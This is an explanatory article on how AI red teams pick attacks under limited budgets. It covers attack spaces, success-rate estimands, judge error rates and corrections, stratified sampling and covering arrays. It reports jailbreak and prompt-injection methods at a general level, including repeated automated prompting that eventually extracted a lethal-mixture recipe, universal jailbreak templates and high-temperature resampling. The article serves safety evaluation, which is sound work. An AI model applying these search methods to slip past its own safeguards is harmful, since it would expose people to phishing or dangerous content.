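# Choosing which few attacks to run in AI red teaming

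## Why almost no possible attack can be tried

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. NIST, the US standards agency, defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* in its glossary as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The system may be a chatbot, or an agent that reads email, browses the web and runs code for its user. *Against The Achilles’ Heel*, a survey of the field by Lin, Mu and colleagues (2025), distinguishes two common kinds of attack. A jailbreak gets a model to break its safety rules, often through the wording of the request. A prompt injection plants instructions in material the model reads, diverting it from its intended task.

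OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) lays out eight phases of a full exercise, from planning and reconnaissance to remediation. Within that process, the team's choice of which attacks to run, out of all those an attacker could try, has a large effect on the result.

Suppose a company wants to know whether its chatbot will write a phishing email. The target is the chatbot, including its settings and any filters around it. The goal is the harmful behaviour the tester tries to produce, here a usable phishing email. A technique is a general way of attacking that can be used for many goals, such as wrapping the request in fiction. An attack is one technique applied to one goal in one concrete form, and a trial is one run of that attack on the target. A judge, which may be a person, a rule or another model, scores the trial as a success or a failure for the attacker. The attack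 success rate (ASR) is the share of successes, under a counting rule that the evaluator has to state.

The threat model is a description of who attacks, for which goals, with what access and how many tries. The attack space is every attack that fits this description. The trial budget is the number of trials the evaluator can run.

### What a trial costs

A single trial against a chatbot costs little. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested flagship models in summer 2026 for the safety organisation FAR.AI. They ran 1,000 randomly assembled attack templates against Grok 4.5, each on at least 40 harmful requests, and found 63 that worked reliably. They put the cost at about $58 per reliable template, which is a little under ten cents a run. They still could not run every combination. Their 1,500 templates (the random ones and 500 built by an expert), 360 requests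 and four models would have made over two million runs, so they screened each template on a few requests and tested only those that passed any further.

Agents cost more to test because the target must work through a whole task in each trial, reading documents and calling tools. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) compared several automated attackers on prompt injection but left out the strongest frontier models because hundreds of attempts per scenario would have exceeded the budget.

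Scoring the answers adds to the cost of each trial. *AutoRISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) used three judge models from different companies and counted an attack as a success when at least two classified it as one. Each trial therefore needed three judge calls as well as the call to the target. The full run that produced its two sets of 200 attack prompts still cost only $116. Human scoring costs much more. *Visual Exclusivity Attacks* (2026) reports paying nine crowd workers $0.96 each per response, or $8.64 to score one trial. At that price, scoring 200 trials would cost about $1,700 and scoring 40,000 would cost about $346,000. Specialists who can tell whether a dangerous procedure would work presumably charge more.

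Evaluators therefore rely on automated judges, with mixed results. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared published judge models with more than 6,000 human labels and found that their accuracy often fell close to chance on the outputs of attacked models. This is partly because the responses were harder to judge, since people labelled only those that a first automated judge had already marked as harmful. A judge that Timm and colleagues built for their own test did better, agreeing with human labels on 89% of 600 responses, but it missed 23.6% of the real successes. Both results are reasons to keep some human scoring, which reduces the number of attacks that evaluators can try.

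### Forty thousand combinations and two hundred trials

Take a modest case. A red team has listed 20 techniques, 10 categories of goal, 10 languages, 5 conversation shapes (a single message, say, or a slow build-up over many turns) and 4 delivery channels, such as the user's own message or a web page that the target reads. Every choice can go with every other, so the number of combinations is

20 × 10 × 10 × 5 × 4 = 40,000.

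The team can afford 200 trials. If it never repeats a combination, it will have touched 0.5% of them.

Attackers also chain techniques. If an attack uses two different techniques and their order matters, the 20 single techniques become 20 × 19 = 380 ordered pairs, and the number of combinations rises to 380 × 2,000 = 760,000. The same 200 trials now cover less than 0.03% of them. Ordered chains of three techniques give 13.7 million combinations. Chains of that length are common. Damianakis and Psounis cite an analysis of curated prompt injections in which the median template combines three techniques.

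These figures do not include differences in wording. Each combination specifies a technique, a goal category, a language, a shape and a channel, but a tester can still word the attack in an unlimited number of ways, and some will work where others fail. Lin and colleagues therefore treat attacking a language model as a search through a vast space of language.

Real catalogues are larger than the invented one. Damianakis and Psounis list 34 techniques, divided into 132 sub-techniques, for prompt injection alone. Timm and colleagues built templates from 67 building blocks, and more than 100 million remained after they ruled out invalid combinations. They ran 1,500, or at most 0.0015%. A bigger budget would help, but almost all possible attacks would still go untried under any plausible budget.

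### The chance of missing every failure

A small sample can still be informative, as any opinion poll shows. How informative it is depends on how common the failures are.

Suppose that a share p of the combinations make the target fail, and that the team draws combinations at random, each with the same chance. Assume for now that a failing combination fails every time and that the judge makes no mistakes. One draw misses the failures with probability 1 − p. Two independent draws both miss with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and n draws all miss with probability

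(1 − p)ⁿ.

If 0.1% of the 40,000 combinations fail, there are 40 bad ones. The chance that 200 random trials hit none of them is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%. If 5% fail, the chance is 0.95²⁰⁰, about 1 in 28,000. (Drawing without repeats changes the 82% by less than a tenth of a percentage point.)

| Share of combinations that fail | 200 trials all miss | 1,000 trials all miss | 3,000 trials all miss |
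|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 82% | 37% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 37% | 0.7% | under 0.01% |
| 1% | 13% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 5% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

So a clean result from 200 random trials is good evidence against a common weakness but very weak evidence against a rare one. (The same formula, solved for the failure rate, gives an upper bound on that rate when no attack succeeds.) The formula doesn't depend on the size of the attack space, so 200 random draws give as much information about the failure rate among 760,000 combinations as among 40,000. But at the same failure rate, a larger space contains more working attacks. A rate of 0.1% among 760,000 combinations means that 760 of them work.

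An attacker who can make more tries than the red team also has a better chance of finding a weakness. If 0.1% of random tries expose a weakness, the red team's 200 trials have about an 80% chance of missing it, while an attacker's 3,000 tries have a 95% chance of finding it. Thousands of tries are realistic. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how testers at the UK's AI Security Institute met a refusal, sent thousands of automated prompts, and eventually got a step-by-step recipe for a lethal mixture.

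### Random error and selection error

Everything in the table assumes that the attacks are sampled at random. A larger budget reduces the random error in an estimate, but it doesn't remove the bias that comes from sampling attacks in some other way.

Random error comes from chance in which attacks are drawn. If the true failure rate is 5%, 200 random trials produce 10 failures on average, but anything from 4 to 16 would be unremarkable, which means a measured rate between 2% and 8%. Quadrupling the number of trials halves the random error, so with 800 trials the likely range narrows to about 3.5% to 6.5%.

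Selection error comes from the way the team picks its attacks. Say that the target never fails in English and fails on 5% of the combinations in the nine other languages, which makes 4.5% overall. A team that tests only in English will measure 0% with 200 trials, and 0% again if it runs all 4,000 English combinations. Worse, the formula will seem to support it, since 200 clean trials all but exclude a 5% failure rate. They do exclude it, for English. The case is not contrived: *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, a 2025 paper, notes that *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025)

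 draws on earlier research in which most testing processes covered only English.

The choice of goals can mislead in the same way. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker reports that his team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harms. A test confined to biology would make that model look much harder to jailbreak on other harms than it is.

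Timm and colleagues measured how much selection matters by drawing two samples of templates from the same 67 building blocks. In the random sample, 63 of 1,000 templates were universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.5, meaning they worked on at least 75% of the requests in at least one of five domains. When an experienced red-teamer assembled the templates, 385 of 500 were. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the counts were 18 of 1,000 and 231 of 500. The 95% interval for Grok's random sample is roughly 5% to 8%, and more random draws would not move it towards the expert's 77%. The random rate is therefore far too low as an estimate of how often a skilled attacker's templates would be universal jailbreaks, though the expert's rate is far too high as an average over all templates. The two samples largely agreed on which domains were weakest in each model, so a biased sample can still rank domains correctly even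 when its success rates are badly off.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction using the measurement-theory terms reliability (sampling variation) and validity (systematic mismeasurement). They regard validity as the main problem in ASR comparisons. A confidence interval covers only sampling variation, and adding trials won't correct a judge that misses a quarter of the successes.

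### One failure, the average rate and the worst case

Chouldechova and colleagues observe that red teams traditionally looked for qualitative information, such as what breaks and how, and only later came to report numbers. Finding an example is simpler than estimating a rate, because the team should try whatever seems most likely to work, and one confirmed success shows that the weakness exists. Choosing attacks this way biases a measured rate. If a team tries its favourite attacks, adjusts them after each refusal and stops when one works, its share of successful trials depends as much on how it searched as on the target.

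A defender needs to know the worst case more than the average success rate. If 40 combinations in 40,000 work, the average is 0.1%, but an attacker who has learned one of the 40 from a forum succeeds every time. Damianakis and Psounis treat robustness as a worst-case property because one working technique is enough. Leaving techniques out of a test can therefore make the target look more robust than it is, but never less, since the weakest point among those tested is never weaker than the weakest point overall.

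Their figures show that measured success rates can differ widely between attacks. One fixed attack succeeded in 10.4% of 949 agent scenarios on the model Qwen3.6-35B, while an attacker model trained in advance succeeded in 84.1%. Part of the gap comes from the trained attacker having up to 41 tries per scenario, but it succeeded in 42.6% on its first try. They also cite a test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but only 36% when the attacker had to keep to a single technique. The general attacker could have used the same technique, but it presumably spread its tries too thinly to get the most out of it.

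No finite test reaches the true worst case, so evaluators often report how much effort it took to break a system. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the time experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. Defences had improved a good deal, but every system tested could still be bypassed in some way.

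### Ways of choosing

With 200 trials and a space of this size, a team has six main ways to choose attacks. It can run a fixed library of known attacks, the same for every target. If the library is too large to run in full, the team can rank the attacks by past success or apparent fit and start at the top. Coverage-guided fuzzing, borrowed from software testing, varies inputs automatically and keeps the variants that trigger new behaviour. A search against one target rewrites failed attacks based on that target's responses. A diversity search looks for a working attack of each kind instead of the single best one. A team with more computing power can train a model to write the attacks.

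## Deciding what the trials should estimate

Suppose the red team uses its 200 trials to run the same 20 attacks on each of 10 goals, and gets 10 successes, one on every goal and each from a different attack. The team could correctly report that 5% of the trials succeeded, that 100% of the goals had at least one successful attack, or that the best single attack worked on only 10% of the goals. People call all three figures an attack success rate, so a team that chooses among them after seeing the results can make the chatbot look nearly safe or completely broken.

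An *estimand* is the quantity that a measured rate should approximate. The team has to choose it before picking attacks, because different estimands call for different trials. To estimate what share of the 40,000 combinations work, the team should draw combinations at random. To learn how many goals an attacker can reach within 20 tries, it has to make 20 tries on each goal, so one try on each of 200 goals isn't enough. The choice is hard to change afterwards. Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments for their critique of published jailbreak results because the existing logs weren't detailed enough to reanalyse.

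They compare the problem to a drug trial. Survival rates of 65% on a new drug and 40% on the old one would suggest the new drug is better, but not if the researchers measured survival at two years for the new drug and at three years for the old one.

### The threat model as a probability

Chouldechova and colleagues write a threat model as three components, (s, D, C), and add a counting rule that turns trials into a rate.

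The success criterion, s, assigns 1 to a response that achieves the goal and 0 to one that doesn't. For the phishing chatbot, s might require an email that a criminal could send without edits, or it might accept any attempt at a phishing email. The criterion is an ideal, something like the ruling of an expert who applies the company's policy without error. The team's judge approximates that ruling and can make mistakes.

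Many researchers never state s. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 23 gave no definition of harm and only 5 developed their own. Most of the others borrowed a definition or let the judge model decide. Some judges count anything short of a refusal as a success, while others count only output that could plausibly do damage. In one of their tests, a model answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates. Two judges flagged it for violence and two others treated it as parody.

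The goal distribution, D, determines which goals matter, how much weight each one gets, and how far a result generalizes. NIST's *New Report* on evaluation statistics (2026) separates accuracy on a benchmark's questions from accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions. Claims about the wider universe need wider confidence intervals because the benchmark's questions are only a sample of it, and two models can differ significantly on the benchmark but not across that universe. The same distinction applies between results on a list of harmful goals and results across the wider universe of similar goals.

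D also matters for comparisons between kinds of harm. If the requests about adult content are crude and those about hate speech are subtle, a gap between the two success rates may only reflect how hard the requests were. Chouldechova and colleagues consider this comparison reasonable when both sets represent the harmful requests that real users send.

The conditions, C, cover the attacker's access, knowledge, computing power and number of tries, and whether the attacker may adjust an attack after seeing the target's responses. The team should also record the target's settings. Anthropic found that its model Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) contains safety guidance, than through the programming interface without a system prompt.

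The simplest counting rule is one-shot: make one try per goal and report the share of goals that succeed. Under best-of-K counting, a goal counts as a success if at least one of K tries works, and the share of such goals is Success@K. For a goal drawn from D,

one-shot rate = P(s = 1 on a single try)

Success@K = P(s = 1 on at least one of K tries).

If each try on a goal succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of K tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. With a 1% chance per try, the chance of at least one success is 39% in 50 tries and 98% in 392. Some evaluators are stricter and credit an attack only if it works across many goals, as Timm and colleagues did when they counted universal jailbreaks.

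### One try against 392

The figure of 392 comes from the main case study by Chouldechova and colleagues, which examines a comparison that Huang and colleagues published in 2023. Huang's team tested two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, a Meta model since replaced by newer ones. Their own new method, Generation Exploitation, put plain harmful requests to the model under many sampling settings. The other, an established method called GCG, optimises a string of text added to the request. They reported success rates of 0.89 for Generation Exploitation and 0.31 for GCG.

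The two methods did not get the same number of chances. For each request, Generation Exploitation sampled 8 responses under each of 49 settings, for a total of 392. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge ruled on that one. GCG ran for 500 optimisation steps, and the judge saw a single response to the final version of its prompt. So 0.89 roughly estimates Success@392, while 0.31 estimates a one-shot rate. Both figures may be accurate, but they can't show which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test that would credit GCG with the best of 392 of the 500 versions it produced.

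They also checked whether the sampling settings alone affected success, using the same 100 requests and taking 49 responses at every setting. Temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is. On the 13B model, the one-shot rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, but success@49 rose with temperature. The one-shot rate rose more clearly on the smaller 7B version, so the settings can affect that rate too.

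Success@49 can rise while the average chance per try stays the same, because it also depends on how that chance is spread across requests. Suppose 20 of 100 requests always succeed and the other 80 never do. The one-shot rate and Success@49 are both 20%. If instead each of the 100 requests succeeds one time in five, the one-shot rate is still 20%, but Success@49 is above 99.9%. Raising the temperature moved Llama 2 toward the second case. Many requests became less likely to succeed on any given try, but others went from practically no chance to a small one, which adds up over 49 tries.

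The last part of the case study used no jailbreaks. Chu and colleagues had compared 17 jailbreak methods, counting the best of about 50 tries for each, and had also reported a baseline for plain requests tried once. On Llama 2 7B Chat that baseline was 0.31, which matches the GCG figure only by coincidence. Chouldechova and colleagues gave the same model the same 160 requests, some of them harmless, 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0, and the success rate was 0.83. The best jailbreak in the original comparison had reached 0.88 ± 0.04, and most of the others were below 0.6. Much of the apparent advantage of a sophisticated jailbreak over a plain request could therefore come from the extra tries.

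The 0.83 should be interpreted cautiously because the two studies used different judges. The case study also assumes its judge is perfect, although 50 tries give a judge 50 chances to mistake a harmless answer for a harmful one. An attacker using an ordinary chat app usually can't set the temperature, so the figure applies only to attackers who can. Resampling is still an easy baseline to run, and there is little evidence that a new attack is an improvement if it doesn't beat resampling under the same counting rule.

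The counting rule still matters on newer models. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested two attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. An attack that makes small random changes to a request did worse than a rival called ADV-LLM on a single try but was ahead by 15 tries, so which attack is stronger depends on K, the number of tries allowed. AI companies have not settled on a common rule. VentureBeat compared their safety documents in mid-2026 and found that Anthropic gave prompt-injection results for Claude Opus 4.8 at 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark, while OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5.

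### How judge error changes the rate

The estimand depends on s, but the team observes only what the judge decides. Two numbers describe the judge's errors. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it marks as successes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it also marks as successes. If the true success rate is a, then, as Chouldechova and colleagues show for one-shot counting,

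expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a).

If the true success rate is 1%, 10,000 trials contain 100 successes and 9,900 failures. A judge with a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.05 correctly flags 90 of the successes and wrongly flags 495 of the failures. The judge is right about 95% of the time, but it flags 585 trials in total, so the measured success rate is about 5.9%, almost six times the true rate.

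With the same judge, other true rates give these results:

| True rate | Measured rate | Share of flagged trials that are real successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 2% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 15% |
| 5% | 9.3% | 49% |
| 20% | 22% | 82% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 95% |

The judge's errors cancel when the true success rate is one in three. Above that, the judge slightly understates the rate. Below it, the judge overstates the rate by more and more as successes get rarer, until almost everything it flags is a mistake. When successes are rare, most attempts are failures that the judge could misread as successes, so the false positive rate matters far more than the true positive rate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect in content moderation at Pinterest. When one item in a thousand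 breaks the rules, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the flagged items false alarms.

A high FPR also makes improvement harder to detect. If a new defence halves the true rate from 1% to 0.5%, the measured rate drops only from 5.85% to 5.43%. For the expected drop to be twice its standard error, each version would need about 2,400 trials with a perfect judge and about 24,000 with this one.

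Best-of-K counting makes the problem worse. If a target never produces a harmful response but the judge independently flags 5% of its harmless ones, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 tries is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%, so the target would appear to fail on nearly every goal. Real judges probably repeat their mistakes on similar responses, which would lower the figure, but the effect still appeared in one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. The attack with the highest reported success rate, a best-of-N method that makes up to 10,000 tries per request, fell to last place after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged responses that people confirmed. The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses per goal instead of stopping at the first.

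Adding a second judge helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. In an illustrative example, Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, suppose that 5% of attacks truly succeed and that a simple pattern-matching scorer has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.3. Only 14% of the attacks it marks as successful really are. Passing those attacks to an independent judge with a true positive rate of 0.85 and a false positive rate of 0.1 raises the share to 57%. Independence is hard to achieve, though. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

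Noumi and colleagues also warn about trials that the scorer can't evaluate, such as a response cut short by the provider's filter, and recommend reporting them separately. Testing tools often record these trials as failed attacks. If cut-offs are more common when an attack is working, which seems likely, this makes the target look safer than it is.

Comparisons between systems can mislead even when successes are common, because a judge can err differently on each system. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. (These figures imply a true positive rate of 0.76 and a false positive rate of 0.16 on the first system, and 0.9 and 0.3 on the second.) Wan and colleagues found a real case with two older Llama models. Their human labels put the success rates at 4.2%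 and 5.0%, which is no clear difference. One automated judge gave 4.4% and 1.9%, and another gave 3.5% and 7.7%, so which model looked weaker depended on the judge.

### Correcting the rate

A team that knows its judge's error rates can turn the formula round:

a = (measured ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For the measured 5.85%, this recovers the true 1%. Statisticians call it the Rogan–Gladen correction. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether two reviewers had made the same criticism of a scientific paper, with a TPR of 87.1% and an FPR of 3.2%. The correction moved rates near 20% by less than a percentage point and had its largest effect on rates of 5% to 8%. By the formula, a raw 5% becomes about 2%.

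The correction depends heavily on the estimate of the FPR. If the team in the worked case believes the FPR is 4% when it is really 5%, the corrected rate is 2.2% instead of 1%. If the team believes the FPR is 6%, the corrected rate is negative. Estimating the FPR to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 human-labelled failures, which would cost roughly $16,000 at the $8.64 per response quoted earlier.

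When successes are rare, it is cheaper to have people check everything the judge flags. At a true rate of 1%, 200 trials produce about 12 flagged responses, of which about two are real successes, and reviewing them all would cost about $100. This review can't find successes the judge didn't flag. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports an extreme case, involving AI agents that handle transactions, in which an automated judge found no defects in a batch where human review confirmed 23. No formula can correct for a judge that flags nothing, so people also need to read a sample of the responses it passed.

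Dobi and colleagues draw their labelled sample by the same random procedure as the items they measure, because a convenient set of examples can misstate the error rates. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that human labellers missed a larger share of positives when positives were rarer. A reviewer who does well on a test set that is half harmful may therefore miss a larger share of harmful responses when most responses are refusals.

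Even a modest human-labelled subset is useful for comparisons. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that tests on raw judge scores reported nonexistent differences far more often than the intended 5% of the time, while tests corrected with human labels stayed near 5%. When the judge's error rates are uncertain, a team can report the corrected figure without relying on it. *ScopeBench* (2026), which measures whether agents stay within the limits set for a task, reports the rate of violations that a program can verify as a lower bound, then the rate with the judge's findings added. It uses the corrected rate only to check how much judge error could matter.

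### From purpose to estimand

The team should start with the decision the result will inform, find the matching row below, and write out the estimand before anyone picks an attack.

| Purpose | What to estimate | How the team may choose attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | No rate; one confirmed success is enough | Any way it likes, including favourites and attacks adjusted after each refusal |
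| Comparing two systems | The difference in one rate, under the same s, D, C and counting rule | The same set for both, chosen without testing either, or the same search with the same budget on each |
| Deciding on release | Success@K for the attackers the company expects, with K fixed in advance | The strongest attacks it can build within C |

A team looking for flaws should have a person confirm each success and should leave the success rate out of its report.

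When a team compares two systems, it must not select attacks in a way that favours either one. Replaying attacks that the team developed against the old version of a chatbot will make the new version look safer than it is, especially if the developers have patched those attacks. The team should also measure the judge's true and false positive rates separately on each system.

For a release decision, the company might estimate the share of 10 equally weighted phishing goals on which a fraudster with an ordinary account and 20 tries gets an email that needs no editing. Running 20 tries on each of the 10 goals uses all 200 trials. Someone outside may have a better attack than the team's, so the company should treat the result as a lower bound on what such a fraudster could achieve. If the company is more concerned about everyday misuse, it should sample harmful requests from real traffic and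 estimate how often they succeed on a single try.

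## Dividing the attack space and covering its combinations

Once the team has chosen an estimand, it has to decide how to spread 200 trials over 40,000 combinations. The usual first step is to describe the attack space by listing its factors, which are the ways attacks differ, and the levels, or values, each factor can take. In the running example, the factors are technique (20 levels), goal category (10), language (10), conversation shape (5) and delivery channel (4). A combination takes one level from each factor.

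In *STELLAR*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) describe safety tests for language models with eight factors, which cover the subject of a request, its style (such as politeness or slang) and small errors such as missing words. These factors give 5,600 combinations. A language model writes a request for each combination the tester selects. Sorokin and colleagues warn that the requests sometimes don't match the intended combinations, so a team should check each request before counting its combination as tested.

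The levels of a factor must be mutually exclusive, so if an attack can chain two techniques, the team needs a second technique factor with "none" as one of its levels. The team should also list the combinations that can't occur. For example, a web page that the target reads only once can't deliver an attack that builds up slowly over many turns.

### Sampling from every part of the space

A simple random sample leaves the spread of trials to chance. There are 200 pairs of a technique and a goal category, so 200 random trials give each pair one trial on average, but about 73 pairs will get none.

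In stratified sampling, the team divides the attack space into non-overlapping groups called strata and draws at random within each one. For instance, drawing ten attacks from each technique guarantees that every technique gets ten trials. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) used a stratified sample to check that their automatic edits to questions had not changed the meaning. They drew five questions from every combination of edit type, strength and source dataset, 300 in all, and two annotators judged that every question had kept its meaning.

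If the team samples some strata more heavily than others, the raw success rate will be wrong for the space as a whole. The correction is to weight each stratum's measured rate r by its share W of the space:

overall rate = W₁r₁ + W₂r₂ + … + Wₕrₕ.

In the earlier example, the target fails only outside English, on 5% of the combinations there. If the team runs 100 trials in English and 100 in the other languages, and sees 0 and 5 successes, the raw success rate is 2.5%. English makes up a tenth of the combinations, so the weighted rate is 0.1 × 0% + 0.9 × 5% = 4.5%, the correct rate across all combinations. If the team instead wants to estimate the success rate in everyday use, and 80% of users write in English, the weights become 0.8 and 0.2 and the same trials give 1%.

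The even split gives the 4.5% figure a standard error of about 2.0 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for a split in proportion to size (20 trials in English and 180 in the rest). A simple random sample also gives about 1.5, so stratifying improves precision little here. Its main benefit is that every stratum gets tested. Stratifying improves precision more when failure rates differ sharply between strata and the team knows roughly where the failures are.

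A team can't stratify on everything. Stratifying on technique and goal category together already makes 200 strata, and running one trial in each uses up the budget. The team can still choose the language, shape and channel of each trial, and a covering array is a systematic way to do so.

### Covering every pair

A t-way covering array is a table with one row for each test and one column for each factor. For any t columns, every combination of their levels appears in at least one row. *A Survey of Constrained Combinatorial Testing* (Wu, Nie and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of font settings in a word processor. Five factors make 72 combinations, but nine tests can cover every pair of settings.

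Pairwise coverage needs fewer trials because each trial covers many pairs at once. In the running example, a trial sets one level for each of five factors, so it covers ten of the 880 pairs. The minimum number of trials depends on the factors with the most levels, because each trial can include only one combination of their levels.

| To include every | Minimum number of trials |
|---|---|
| Single level | 20 |
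| Pair of levels | 20 × 10 = 200 |
| Triple | 20 × 10 × 10 = 2,000 |
| Set of four | 20 × 10 × 10 × 5 = 10,000 |
| Full combination | 40,000 |

The minimum of 200 trials is enough to cover every pair of values. The techniques are numbered from 0 to 19 and the goal categories from 0 to 9, and each combination of technique and category gets one trial. The trial's language is the remainder when the sum of the two numbers is divided by 10, so each technique is paired with every language once and each category with every language twice. Its shape is the remainder when twice the technique number plus the category number is divided by 5. Its channel is set the same way, but with three times the technique number, and the trials with a remainder of 4 are spread over the four channels.

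These 200 trials include every pair, but they cover at most 200 (10%) of the 2,000 triples of technique, category and language. If the target fails only for one technique on one category in one language, the array will probably miss that failure.

Extra factors add few tests as long as each has few levels. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives six tests that cover every pair of settings among ten on–off switches, which have 1,024 combinations. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2018), an early application to machine learning, describes a driving scenario with 16 factors and about 31 billion combinations. An array of 47 simulations covered all 2,562 pairs, which left 153 of the 200 available simulations for exploring around the most promising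 cases. The red team in the running example has no trials left after covering its pairs. If it merged its 20 techniques into 10 families, the minimum would drop to 100 trials, but a family might then seem ineffective because the team tried its weakest technique.

Impossible combinations complicate the design. In the font example, a character can't be both superscript and subscript, which rules out three of the nine tests. Deleting those tests would also lose the possible pairs they contain. Serra and colleagues explain that finding the smallest pairwise array for on–off factors is easy without forbidden pairs but NP-hard with them, meaning that no known method solves every large case efficiently. In practice, teams use software that finds a reasonably small array.

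A trial may succeed because of a single level, any of the combination's ten pairs or a larger set, and the team has to change one factor at a time in further trials to find out which. The team can also use the array to estimate the share of all combinations that work, if it numbers the levels of each factor at random before building it. Each combination then has the same chance of selection, so the share of trials that succeed is an unbiased estimate.

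### How many factors a software fault needs

Software testers adopted covering arrays because most of their recorded faults involved few factors. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo counted how many conditions had to hold together to trigger each failure. If a microwave oven failed only when the power was on high and the timer was at 20 minutes, the count would be two.

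Of 342 recalls of medical devices with software faults, 109 had enough detail to analyse. Testing all pairs of settings (pairwise testing) would have caught 97% of those, and the most complex fault took four conditions to trigger. In an early web browser and web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures, and none needed more than six. In a NASA spacecraft planner, pairwise tests found over 80% of two kinds of bug in the planning software but only about half of the engine and interface bugs.

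NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* uses the term "interaction rule" for the pattern that all or nearly all failures involve between one and six factors. If no failure involves more than t factors, a t-way array reveals every failure that an exhaustive test would. NIST adds that this doesn't guarantee finding all defects, because nobody knows t in advance.

The records are biased toward faults that need few conditions, because they contain only failures that somebody noticed and described, and a fault that needs seven conditions is less likely to show up. Kuhn and colleagues also limit their argument to factors with a few discrete values and to software that doesn't depend on complex sequences of events. AI red teaming can fall outside both limits, since wording has no short list of values and an attack can build up over a long conversation.

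### No comparable rule for language models

Nobody seems to have shown that language models under attack follow the interaction rule, under which failures involve only a few factors. NIST and Virginia Tech's project *Combinatorial Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* develops ways to measure how well test inputs cover real conditions, but it reports no such rule for language models. *TestifAI* (2026) describes the rule as an assumption of combinatorial testing, and notes that earlier applications to deep learning aimed for diverse inputs without modelling how interactions change a system's behaviour.

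Research on pairs of factors has given mixed results. Bugnot, Choio and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Jailbreaking*, tested all 132 ordered pairs of 12 techniques on 520 harmful requests and three models, including the now outdated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Most pairs did no better than the stronger technique alone, and the few that did varied by model. In some pairs, one technique erased the other, so a team that counted planned pairs would have overstated what it tested. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) measured the effect of translating separate parts of a request and detected an interaction on refusals, of about five percentage points, in only one of eight tests.

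Other interactions are large. *SameFact* (2026) measured how strongly safety facts changed a model's first action, under two framings and two sets of choices. For a Mistral model, switching the set of choices lowered that sensitivity by 9.7 points under one framing and raised it by 18.3 under the other. A team that tested only one framing and assumed the result held for the other would have got the direction wrong. A pairwise array would include all four combinations of framing and choices.

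It is harder to tell whether failures often need three or more factors. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) exposed 16 models to hazards such as injected instructions and technical faults, separately and together. In the combined runs, 18.9% of failures did not appear in any of the matching single-hazard runs. Two hazards might have been enough to cause these failures, and some may be due to chance differences between runs. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) tests all 27 combinations of three factors with three levels each, but its measure of a three-way interaction subtracts only the effect of each factor alone, so it also picks up interactions between just two factors.

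Sorokin and colleagues compared a 4-way array with random sampling on six models, and the two found similar numbers of failures. This is weak evidence against arrays, because an array spreads trials evenly over the levels and should have about the same average success rate as a random sample. An array should be better at reaching unusual combinations, but it didn't find more varied failures either. It reached 88–96% of the clusters of similar failures, compared with 89–96% for random sampling. A search that learned from earlier results found more failures than both.

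### What a reduced set of tests missed in M3-Test

Measuring what a small selection misses requires running every combination. Wan and Wang did this in November 2026 for models that answer questions about images, using harmless changes instead of attacks. They applied five kinds of image change, such as blur, and five kinds of text change, such as typing errors, each at four strengths. Every question therefore had 20 image versions and 20 text versions, which combine into 400 joint versions. With 1,500 questions and four models, the full test produced 2.6 million responses.

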